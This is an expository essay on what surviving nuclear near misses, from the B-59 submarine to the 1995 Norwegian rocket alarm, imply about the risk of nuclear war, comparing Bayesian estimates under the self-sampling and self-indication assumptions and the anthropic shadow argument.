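# What surviving nuclear near misses says about the risk of nuclear war: the anthropic argument under the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

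## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A nuclear near miss is an incident or crisis that could have led to nuclear war but did not. There have been many since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. No government used a nuclear weapon against an enemy in the eighty years that followed, although false alarms, panic and misread signals brought a government close to it several times. People disagree about how much we can learn from this record about the risk of nuclear war.

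Some people infer from eighty years without a nuclear war, despite many occasions for one, that the risk in any given year is low and that near misses seldom lead to war. The anthropic argument is that this record would look the same whether survival was likely or a fluke. If a nuclear war had ended humanity in 1962 or 1983, nobody would be here to study the record, so anyone who studies it must find that no such war took place. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an essay written against this view, begins with an extreme version of it, in which humanity could have blown itself up in the 1960s in 99% of all possible worlds and you would still be born in one of the rest. "Anthropic shadow" is the usual name for the catastrophes that no one could find in their own past, and for the claim that their absence makes survivors underestimate the danger.

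Each reading sounds reasonable on its own, but the two conflict. Resolving the conflict requires care about what a near miss is, what a probability is, and how to reason when your evidence and your existence are linked.

### Four near misses

On 1 October 1962, as part of the Soviet deployment that led to the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed events on one of them, B-59. On the night of 27 October the submarine surfaced to recharge its batteries and met American destroyers, searchlights, aircraft twenty or thirty metres overhead and bursts of cannon fire. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling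 officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The evidence that Arkhipov vetoed a launch is less clear than popular accounts suggest. The men who described Savitsky's order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but in his only public account, in 1997, he left out his own part and described the use of nuclear weapons only as something that could have happened. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost forty years, and the Americans did not know at the time how close they had come to a nuclear attack.

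On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to a later document release by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Most accounts blame a technician who put a training tape into the wrong computer. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), that explanation is a distortion, and NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure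 could not be reproduced.

A well-known story about the 1979 false alarm may describe a different alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting an attack by 2,200 missiles. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association puts it on 3 June 1980, during a run of three more false alarms that spring. The November screens showed 1,400 missiles rather than 2,200, which is some reason to prefer the later date. Anyone who wants to count near misses soon runs into conflicting accounts like these.

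*Observer selection effects*, a handout by Sandberg from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists the other two incidents among the close calls of the nuclear age. On 26 September 1983, unusual atmospheric conditions set off an alarm in a Soviet early-warning system. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to judge it, decided it was false and, against protocol, did not report an attack. On 25 January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Norway launched a scientific rocket that triggered a Russian military alert, which went up the whole chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin.

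After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told President Carter that the people reading the data were a safeguard and that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the same alarms, was much less sure. He thought that if one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, jumpier officials might have launched bombers or worse. Brown and Sagan in effect disagree about the chance that a near miss turns into a war. If that chance is close to zero, as Brown's view implies, the long peace is no surprise, but if it is large, the world has been lucky.

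### Chances, beliefs and Bayes's rule

That number is an objective chance, so it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks today. On the night of Petrov's alarm, there was some chance that the officer on duty would report an attack and that his superiors would act on it. That chance depended on the officer's training and temperament, the warning system, and relations between Moscow and Washington.

A degree of belief, unlike a chance, is how confident a person is given what that person knows. Bostrom (2002) connects the two in *Anthropic Bias*, the book that set most of this subject's vocabulary, using the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. If you know the chance of an event, your degree of belief in it should equal that chance, unless you have other relevant information. For example, if you have seen a fair coin land heads, your degree of belief that it did should be close to 1, even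 though the chance of heads was one half.

The anthropic argument concerns whether our survival should change how strongly we believe that the chance of war was small. Its defenders do not claim that the existence of people in the 2020s helped calm Savitsky. Sandberg warns against that confusion, explaining that observers do not change the past but only look at it from a privileged position.

Bayes's rule describes how belief should move when evidence comes in. Its handiest form uses odds, meaning the ratio of two probabilities. For two rival hypotheses A and B,

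new odds of A to B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

Bostrom gives an example with two identical urns. One holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a coin to choose an urn, draw a ball, and get number 7. Before the draw, the odds of the ten-ball urn to the million-ball urn were 1:1. The probability of drawing number 7 is 1/10 from the ten-ball urn and 1/1,000,000 from the other, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. So the odds are now 100,000:1, and you should be about 99.999% sure that you have the ten-ball urn.

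Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more probable under one than under the other. If it is equally probable under both, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. Defenders of the anthropic argument say this applies to the absence of nuclear war, because people alive to look will find it whether the world is safe or dangerous. The debate is about which probability to put into Bayes's rule, and hardly anyone in it disputes the rule itself.

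The anthropic argument's way of filling in the rule is plainly right in some cases. Suppose you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. This would normally be good evidence that the pond has few small fish, but not if your net can't hold small ones, because then you would catch only long fish in any pond. Bostrom uses the net to introduce observation selection effects, in which the filter is that someone must exist to make the observation. For example, the fact that intelligent life arose on Earth is not evidence that it arises easily, because every intelligent species will find that its own planet produced intelligent life.

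But he holds that the evidence is neutral only if intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under either hypothesis. A hypothesis under which there would probably be no observers anywhere does become less likely, because it made our observation improbable. With billions of planets, the condition is easy to meet. But humanity has had one Cold War on one planet, and it is far from obvious that the condition holds for a hypothesis under which nuclear war would very probably have devastated that planet.

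### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

To go further, we need a rule for the probability that *you* would make a given observation. Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* describes two rules that have shaped the debate since.

Under the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in a set called your reference class. SSA by itself does not settle who belongs to that class. Bostrom does not assume that a lottery placed you where you are. Under SSA, given a hypothesis about the world, the probability that you have a certain property is the share of observers in the class who have it. If a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, each prisoner should be 90% confident that his own cell is blue. If they all bet that way, ninety win.

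Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your own existence as evidence. Other things equal, you weight each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if it were true, so twice as many observers means twice the weight. Bostrom presents SIA as an addition to SSA, but many later writers use "SIA" for the two together, and it has that meaning from here on.

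*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes the two assumptions as procedures for predicting what you will see. Under SSA, you pick a possible universe at random according to its probability, leaving out empty ones, and then pick an observer in it at random. Under SIA, you pick the universe according to its probability multiplied by its population, and then pick an observer in the same way.

A thought experiment by Bostrom shows the size of the effect. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard in a dark room. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of the people it created, and you know the setup but cannot see your beard. How likely is tails?

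Under SSA, your existence is no evidence about the coin, since somebody would exist either way, so the odds of tails to heads start at 1:1. Then the light comes on and you see that your beard is black. This was certain on tails but had a probability of one half on heads, so the odds move to 2:1 for tails. Under SIA, the odds start at 1:2 because heads makes twice as many people, and seeing the black beard doubles them to 1:1. The same observations therefore give tails a probability of 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

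If the machine instead puts a rock in the other room on heads, in place of the white-bearded man, the odds under SSA stay at 1:1 after you see your black beard. No one could have found himself to be a rock, so you were certain to be the man with the black beard on heads as well as on tails. So under SSA, what you should believe about the coin depends on whether the thing in the other room belongs to your reference class, even though you know you are not it.

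Rocks are easy to exclude from the reference class, but Bostrom lists harder cases, among them chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who know nothing of the experiment, people who could apply SSA but happen not to think of it, and superintelligent computers. For nuclear near misses, another hard case is a farmer who died in 1500, who was an observer by any ordinary standard but could never have asked what the near misses of the Cold War mean. One also has to decide whether to count people or moments. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* describes a version of SSA that Bostrom came to prefer, which treats your present observer-moment, one person at one time, as a random draw from a class of such moments. The class can then differ from one moment of a person's life to another.

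Neither assumption is generally accepted. Bostrom rejects SIA, and the astronomer Ćirković finds no compelling reason to accept it, but the physicist Ken Olum has defended it.

### The doomsday argument

The best-known application of these ideas is the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived in the early 1980s and the philosopher John Leslie first set out in print in 1989. It is the urn example with people in place of balls.

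Suppose that either 1 billion or 1 trillion humans will ever live, that the two totals are equally probable to begin with, and that you know your number in the order of birth. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses the number 45,639,104. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the probability of having that number is 1 in 1 billion if the total is a billion, and 1 in 1 trillion if it is a trillion. The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so the odds shift from 1:1 to 1000:1 in favour of the smaller total, and you should conclude that humanity will almost certainly end early.

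The argument shifts the odds, but the final probability still depends on the initial one. In Bostrom's illustration, the totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion, and a person who initially gives the smaller one only a 5% probability ends at about 98%. Someone with strong independent grounds for expecting a long future would shift their odds by the same factor and could still be fairly confident of one. Leslie made this point too, and thought the argument was a reason to make more effort to prevent catastrophes, including nuclear war.

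Under SIA the shift disappears. The world with a trillion people has a thousand times as many observers, so before you look at your birth number the odds of the smaller total to the larger are 1:1000. Learning your birth number then multiplies those odds by 1000, as it did under SSA, which makes them 1:1. The two effects cancel whatever the totals. Ćirković argues against SIA but calls the cancellation "certainly beyond doubt" and credits the proof to Kopf, Krtouš and Page in 1994. Some writers see the cancellation as a reason to believe SIA. Bostrom thinks it may be the best argument for SIA, but not a sufficient one.

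The total number of observers could be small because a nuclear war ends humanity. So a hypothesis that near misses often become wars is also a hypothesis about how many people there are likely to be. That number matters under both SSA and SIA, but in different ways.

### An example with fixed numbers

This example compares two possible worlds, a safe one and a dangerous one, over N = 80 years. In both worlds the chance of a near miss is c = 1/8 a year. The chance w that a near miss becomes a war is 2% in the safe world and 30% in the dangerous one. People look back and see k = 10 near misses and no war. They initially considered the two worlds equally likely, so the odds of the safe world to the dangerous one, the order used throughout, start at 1:1. A war leaves no observers unless stated otherwise. The figures are illustrative, not estimates.

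The chance of war in a given year is c × w, which comes to 0.25% in the safe world and 3.75% in the dangerous one. The chance of getting through all 80 years without a war is s = (1 − cw)^N, about 0.82 in the safe world and 0.047 in the dangerous one. What the odds should be after seeing the record depends on several choices:

- Which probability to put into Bayes's rule. It could be the probability that we survive and see this record, the joint likelihood, in which survival counts as evidence. Or it could be the probability of this record given that we survive, the conditional likelihood, which takes survival for granted.
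- Whether the evidence is only that there was no war, or also that there were ten near misses and not two or thirty.
- SIA or SSA.
- How many people live after the dangerous period. Call r the number of observers after it divided by the number before it. A long and populous future makes r large, and under SSA that can matter, as it did in the doomsday argument.
- Who belongs to the reference class: everyone who ever lived, or only people in a position to ask the question.
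- Whether a war really leaves no one. Let m be the share of observers left after a war. Everything above supposes m = 0, and a war with many survivors would leave people who could see it in their own history.
- Whether to use SSA or SIA at all, since some writers think the question has an answer without either.

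## Estimating the risk from the record alone

We can get the simplest estimate by setting aside the question of who is observing the record and treating eighty years without nuclear war like eighty days without rain. We assume that a nuclear war breaks out in any given year with some chance p, that p never changes, and that the outcome in one year has no effect on the next. We also assume that we start with no idea what p is. A common way to express this is a uniform prior, a starting belief that gives equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1.

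The probability of T years without a war is (1 − p)^T, because the world must avoid war in every one of them. By Bayes's rule, you multiply your starting belief in each value of p by this probability, which reduces the weight on high values. The chance of eighty years without a war is about 1 in 4,600 if p is 10%, but 45% if p is 1%. With a uniform prior, your new average for p is the integral of p(1 − p)^T from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of (1 − p)^T over the same range, which equals 1/(T + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace found this rule in the eighteenth century.

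Sandberg did this calculation in a footnote for T = 70, leaving out 1945. The mean is about 1.4% a year, and the 90% interval runs from 0.07% to 4.1%, an almost sixtyfold range. He adds that the estimate does not account for observer selection effects. Ten more years without a nuclear war lower the mean to 1/82, or 1.2%. On the same assumptions, a world that has gone eighty years without a nuclear war has an almost exactly even chance of going another eighty.

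### Splitting the risk into near misses and escalation

That estimate makes no use of the near misses. To bring them in, use the product c × w from the running example, but treat both the chance of a near miss and the chance that it becomes a war as unknown. If you see k near misses in N years and no war, the probability of that record is proportional to

c^k × (1 − c)^(N − k) × (1 − w)^k.

The part with c in it has no w, and the part with w has no c, so you can estimate each separately. With a uniform prior on both, the mean of c is (k + 1)/(N + 2) and the mean of w is 1/(k + 2). Multiplying them gives a mean yearly risk of (k + 1)/((N + 2)(k + 2)). For N = 80 the results are:

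| Near misses seen (k) | Mean of c | Mean of w | Mean yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.61% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 25% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 8.3% | 1.12% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 3.1% | 1.18% |
| 80 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.20% |

A near miss that ends without war is evidence that dangerous incidents are more frequent, but also that each one is less likely to lead to war. After the first few near misses, these two effects almost cancel. Going from no near misses to ten nearly doubles the estimate, but going from ten to eighty adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate never rises above about 1.2%, its value before the split.

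In the top row, someone who has seen no near misses and no war ends at 0.61%, half the figure from the simpler calculation, although the war record is the same. The difference comes from the priors. A uniform prior on p has a mean of 50% a year, while uniform priors on c and w give their product a mean of 25%. Both means are absurdly high as estimates of the risk of nuclear war, and neither choice of priors has a better claim to represent ignorance. So even people who try to keep their opinions out of the calculation can get answers that differ by a factor of two.

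### The running example

The two worlds of the running example have the same c, so every factor containing c cancels and only w affects the result. The chance of getting through ten near misses without war is 0.98^10, or 0.817, in the safe world and 0.70^10, or 0.028, in the dangerous world. The ratio of 28.9 moves the odds in favor of the safe world from 1:1 to 28.9:1, a probability of 96.7%. The yearly risk of war, averaged over the two worlds, drops from 2% to 0.37%.

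Each near miss that doesn't lead to nuclear war multiplies the odds in favor of the lower risk by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, so ten in a row multiply them by about 29. This calculation uses the joint likelihood, which counts survival as evidence, and people who think survivors underestimate the risk object to counting it.

The starting odds matter as much as they did in the doomsday argument. Someone who begins by thinking the dangerous world is ten times as likely as the safe one ends with odds of 2.9:1 for the safe world, or a probability of 74%. Someone who begins by thinking the dangerous world is a hundred times as likely ends with a probability of 22% for the safe world, and so still thinks the world is probably dangerous after eighty years without nuclear war.

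### How firmly you held your first opinion

Two people with the same average estimate can learn very different amounts from the same record. In the blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) imagines someone in October 1962 who thinks there was a 25% chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war and a 4% chance each year of another crisis as bad. These are w and c again, and multiplying them gives a risk of 1% a year. After 62 years without a war, the estimate falls to 0.637% if the person's prior was wide, with 1% as the average of many values that seemed possible, but only to 0.986% if it was narrow, with nearly all its weight close to 1%.

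A formula shows why. For the standard family of priors in this kind of problem, the beta distributions, the width of the prior works like a number of years n that you have, in effect, already watched:

new mean = old mean × n/(n + T).

The uniform prior has an old mean of 1/2 and n = 2, so the formula gives 1/(T + 2), as before. Dynomight's wide prior behaves like about 109 years of earlier experience. The narrow one behaves like about 4,400 years, so another 62 hardly change its estimate.

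Dynomight thinks a narrow prior is indefensible here, because the politics that might lead to nuclear war are too complicated for anyone to be sure that the risk is almost exactly 1%. We should therefore lower our estimates, but only a little. By the formula, another thousand years without nuclear war would lower the estimate from the wide prior to about 0.1%. Dynomight gives the example of a friend who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months, stays unhurt and calls the hobby safe. You had strong reasons to think it dangerous, and a few months without injury are too little evidence to outweigh them.

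The argument against the narrow prior is persuasive, but it doesn't settle where a wide prior should be centred. After the same 62 years, the uniform prior gives 1.6% a year, about two and a half times Dynomight's answer. Eighty years is long enough to rule out a yearly risk of 10%, but people who start from different reasonable guesses could still disagree on whether the risk is 0.5% or 1.5%.

### Risks that change over time

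All these calculations assume that the yearly chance of nuclear war has stayed the same since 1945. But the probability of a record without war depends almost entirely on the sum of the yearly risks, whatever their timing. A steady risk of 1% a year gives a 45% chance of eighty years without nuclear war. So does a risk of 2% a year for the first forty years and none for the next forty, or no risk until the mid-1980s and 2% a year since. These three cases fit the record equally well, but the risk of war in the coming years is very different in each.

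Some historians think the danger came early. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, most of the risk fell in the first seventeen years of the record, and today's risk is well below 1.2%. Someone who sees new danger in the war in Ukraine or the tension over Taiwan could use the same arithmetic to argue that today's risk is well above that figure.

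Work on conventional war suggests that eighty years is too short to reveal such a change in the pattern of wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a model with a constant risk of war to wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Most of the histories simulated from the model contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003, so a long peace can easily occur without any change in the underlying danger. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait between conflicts that kill at least ten million people at 136 years, so seventy years of peace is too little to tell us much about the chance of a third world war. Both studies cover wars of every kind, and there is even less evidence about nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have fought one.

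### Near misses that are alike, linked or hidden

The figure of 28.9:1 also depends on treating ten near misses as ten separate tests, each with the same chance of ending in war, but the incidents on the best-known list are clustered. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, describes thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Four of them fall in October and November 1962, and two more in the autumn of 1983. Incidents within one crisis share the same leaders and the same level of alarm, so if the leaders' caution prevented one from becoming a war, it probably helped with the others too. Sandberg has modelled tension as rising and falling in steps, which produces such clusters. If the ten near misses in the running example amounted to only five independent tests, the odds for the safe world would be 5.4:1.

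The near misses may also have differed greatly in how dangerous they were. Suppose that in the dangerous world one of the ten had a 30% chance of becoming a war and the other nine had 2%, as in the safe world. The odds would then be just 1.4:1. We would have learned almost nothing about whether the world once survived a crisis by luck, because a single lucky escape is not very improbable. This is a problem for the many people whose view of nuclear risk rests on the Cuban missile crisis. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to view nuclear crises as a group with a shared underlying logic but disagree about what that logic is.

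Governments have strong incentives to hide near misses, so the true number is presumably higher than the public one, as Bennett points out in *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on how to assess the risk of nuclear use. He adds that some of the people involved in a near miss may not know it was one. Aghlani, in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, expects that secrecy conceals further cases. The Chatham House report, which he co-wrote, warns against treating the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea as evidence of safety.

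Learning of hidden near misses need not raise the estimated risk of war much, because they too ended without war. With uniform priors, learning that there were twenty near misses in eighty years rather than ten would raise the estimate of c from 13% to 26% and lower the estimate of w from 8.3% to 4.5%, so the yearly risk would rise only from 1.12% to 1.16%. In the running example, where c is fixed, ten more quiet near misses would even be strong evidence for the safe world. Secrecy matters more because it keeps us from examining how the hidden incidents ended. We would learn much more about w from a file showing that a launch failed because a man happened to be standing in a stairway than from another entry on a list.

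### The dispute over how close the near misses were

Lewis and colleagues did read the files, along with testimonies and interviews, and concluded that the world has been lucky. They argue that people prevented disaster several times by using their own judgement, often against protocol, and that nobody can be sure the next person will do the same. They therefore think inadvertent nuclear use is more likely than most people had supposed. The earlier research they cite includes *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by Scott Sagan, who worried about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The book examines accidents and organisations in the American nuclear forces.

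Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and came to the opposite conclusion. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved responsibly and carefully, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war and some were very far from it. He rejects the idea that luck prevented catastrophe.

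Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Lewis and colleagues, in their Chatham House report, list thirteen cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, and leave out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because it does not fit that description. Bennett lists twelve situations in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons, from a proposal for a preventive strike during the Berlin crisis of 1948 to the Middle East war of 1973, and separately lists thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. Only the Cuban missile crisis and the 1973 war appear in both Bennett's twelve and the Chatham House list.

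The choice of list makes little difference to the estimated yearly risk. With uniform priors, thirteen near misses in eighty years give a risk of 1.14%, and all forty-nine of Tertrais's cases give 1.20%. The estimate of w changes more, from 6.7% for the short list to 2% for the long one. Counting minor alarms as near misses increases the number of near misses but makes each one less dangerous on average.

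The estimate therefore depends on how dangerous particular incidents were. The record is good evidence that they were not all very dangerous, but it barely distinguishes between low values of w. If each of ten near misses had carried the 25% chance of war that Dynomight's character gives to the Cuban crisis, the chance of getting through all of them would have been under 6%. But if Tertrais is right and w was more like 0.1%, the chance of all ten ending without war would have been 99%, against 82% if w was 2%. The evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.2, although the yearly risk differs twentyfold. Deciding between the two means asking, as the historians do, how many more things would have had to go wrong in each case.

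People disagree about how far to trust that kind of detail. The online post *How good is humanity at coordination?* recounts a typical argument between its writer, who finds the history of nuclear weapons shockingly reckless, and people who prefer to judge by clear outcomes. These people say that accounts of recklessness are unreliable, and that the clear question anyone could have bet on in 1945 was how many nuclear weapons would be fired in anger over the next fifty years, to which the answer was zero. The writer admits to losing that bet, having perhaps given 30% to the outcome that happened, but claims to have won many smaller ones, such as whether anybody would build a doomsday machine. By Bayes's rule, a 30% prediction of peace lowers the odds of the pessimist's view by a factor of about three relative to the view of an optimist who was certain of peace. Each reckless act to which the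 pessimist gave 30% and the optimist 5% raises those odds by a factor of six.

That would be a strong reply if the optimists had really given 5%, but nobody wrote those predictions down in 1945. It also matters whether reckless acts make war more likely. People who think fear of retaliation keeps the peace could expect governments to do alarming things, such as building a doomsday machine, and still avoid war.

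### What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers have also surveyed experts. In the largest such survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Members of the public, in a shorter version, said 10%.

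Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted them to yearly rates. The table compares several of these with their own results, with the 2024 figures spread evenly over the years to 2045. It also includes Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a set of forecasts that the prediction platform commissioned after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
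|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, 80 years without war | Nuclear war | 1.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Combat use of nuclear weapons by 2047 | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Loss of a tenth of humanity to nuclear weapons by 2030 | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.06% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
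| 110 experts, 2024 | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 0.05% |

Most of these estimates are well below 1.2%. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since a war that kills ten million people is less likely than a nuclear weapon being used at all. The 2005 experts, who estimated the chance of even a single attack, gave the highest figure. The rest of the gap comes from beliefs that don't rest on the record alone. Participants with low estimates in the 2024 survey stressed how well deterrence has worked, a judgment based partly on the same decades without nuclear war. Those with high estimates pointed to current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. The Metaculus forecasters thought their 0.35% was close to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

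Forecasters also disagree far more than the medians show. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers ran three workshops with thirty-six experts and forecasters, who considered imaginary crises in 2029 that began with twenty-five deaths. For each crisis, the participants estimated the chance of moving from one threshold to the next, through a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert and the first use of a nuclear weapon, up to an attack on an American state, in effect breaking w into steps. The researchers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to deep disagreements about how escalation works. They also cite an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month, and the highest estimate was four million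 times the lowest.

Forecasters usually improve by checking their predictions against what happens, but they can't do this for nuclear war. Their estimates can still change what governments do. The Carnegie researchers cite the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence saw a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. That assessment apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

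Expert opinion can change quickly even when the record barely does. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey, in which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, questioned 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. Of these, 78% expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, up from 52% a year earlier, and the share expecting Russia to use one fell from 26% to 15%. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they don't convert into a yearly risk. But one more quiet year lowers the uniform-prior estimate only from 1.23% to 1.22%, so the respondents were presumably reacting to something else, unless the panel had changed. Commenting on the results, Amy Woolf, a former nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, suggested that respondents may have become less worried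 about Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

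## The claim that survivors underestimate the risk

Every estimate from the record so far has counted survival as evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this misleads survivors, because people who estimate the frequency of a catastrophe from their own past will systematically put it too low if the catastrophe could have prevented them from existing.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe. It happens during some stretch of the past with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. (Sandberg's handout uses Q for the opposite, the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone.) Among people who are alive afterwards, the probability of finding the catastrophe in their past is

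PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

This probability is smaller than P whenever Q is below 1. Ćirković and his co-authors divide P by it to get what they call the overconfidence parameter, (1 − P + PQ)/Q.

Ćirković and his co-authors use the example of a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a one in two chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. Of a thousand Earths, 500 have the eruption, and 50 of those still have people afterwards. The 500 without an eruption also have people, so 50 of the 550 inhabited Earths, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. They conclude that the actual probability, one in two, is 5.5 times what survivors would initially estimate from their own past.

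The factor grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. At Q = 0, when nobody survives, it is infinite, and they write that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. If a nuclear war would leave no observers, we could learn nothing about the chance of war from eighty years without one.

They do not draw that conclusion about nuclear war themselves. They count nuclear war among the risks to humanity's existence but deal mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, and they note that deep history is seldom much help in assessing man-made risks. Their main evidence is the record of craters on Earth. The largest are nearly all very old, with the clear exception of Chicxulub, from the impact 65 million years ago. They argue that a giant impact within the last million years would have left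 nobody to find the crater, so the absence of such a crater does not show that giant impacts are rare.

### Taking survival for granted

The disagreement is over whether to divide the joint likelihood, which counts survival as evidence, by the survival chance s. Dividing gives the conditional likelihood, which takes survival for granted and so leaves out any evidence from survival itself.

In the running example, survival alone is 17.4 times as probable in the safe world as in the dangerous one. The table gives the odds for the safe world and the yearly risk of war averaged over the two worlds.

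| Evidence | Odds, joint likelihood | Yearly risk | Odds, conditional likelihood | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war in 80 years | 17.4:1 | 0.44% | 1:1 | 2.0% |
| No war and ten near misses | 28.9:1 | 0.37% | 1.66:1 | 1.6% |

Someone who takes survival for granted learns nothing from the absence of war. The number of near misses still changes the odds a little, to 1.66:1, but the estimated risk is more than four times as high as it is under the joint likelihood.

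Both columns are calculated correctly, but they answer different questions. The joint likelihood suits someone who was unsure whether humanity would survive, while the conditional likelihood suits someone who was sure of survival before considering other evidence. The same choice arises with the origin of life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that the existence of life can still be evidence because this doesn't explain why a world with observers came about at all.

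### The dog that doesn't bark

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gives the most thorough defence of the joint likelihood. It starts with a case that nobody disputes and changes one detail at a time until the case matches our own.

Jacob wants to know how often a coin lands heads. He flips it many times and becomes confident that the chance of heads is close to the share of heads he has seen. Suppose that his dog, Gemma, barks at each head with some known probability, but she never barks during the flips. Her silence should not change his estimate of the coin, because he has counted the heads. Once he knows their number, the chance that she stays quiet depends only on that number and her probability of barking at each head, so it is the same whether the coin is fair or bent. If he had not counted the heads, her silence would suggest that there had been few.

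An eruption is like a coin landing heads, and an eruption that kills everyone is like a bark. If the analogy holds, the deadliness of eruptions gives people no reason to correct the frequency they observe. Burock (2025) makes the related point in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that reasoning about selection effects applies to anything we find through an uncertain selection process, whether or not observers are involved.

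The mathematics of the 2010 paper gives the same result. Its second model allows for N possible disasters, each of which occurs with probability α and, if it occurs, kills everyone with probability β. The probability that someone is alive and finds k past disasters is given by the formula used for the estimates from the record alone, with α for c and β for w, multiplied by the number of ways to choose k disasters out of N. As before, you can estimate the two chances separately if your priors for them are independent, so the lethality of the disasters does not bias the estimate of how often they occur. Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which two of four possible disasters occurred. With their uniform priors, the average estimate of α is exactly one half, the frequency that the survivors observe.

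The published paper has an error in its formula for updated probabilities. The formula should divide the likelihood by its total over all values of α and β, which the paper correctly gives as 1/((1 + k)(1 + N)), but it multiplies by that total instead. For ten disasters out of eighty, the updated probabilities would add up to about one in 800,000 rather than 1. The error does not change which values are most likely, because it multiplies every value by the same constant.

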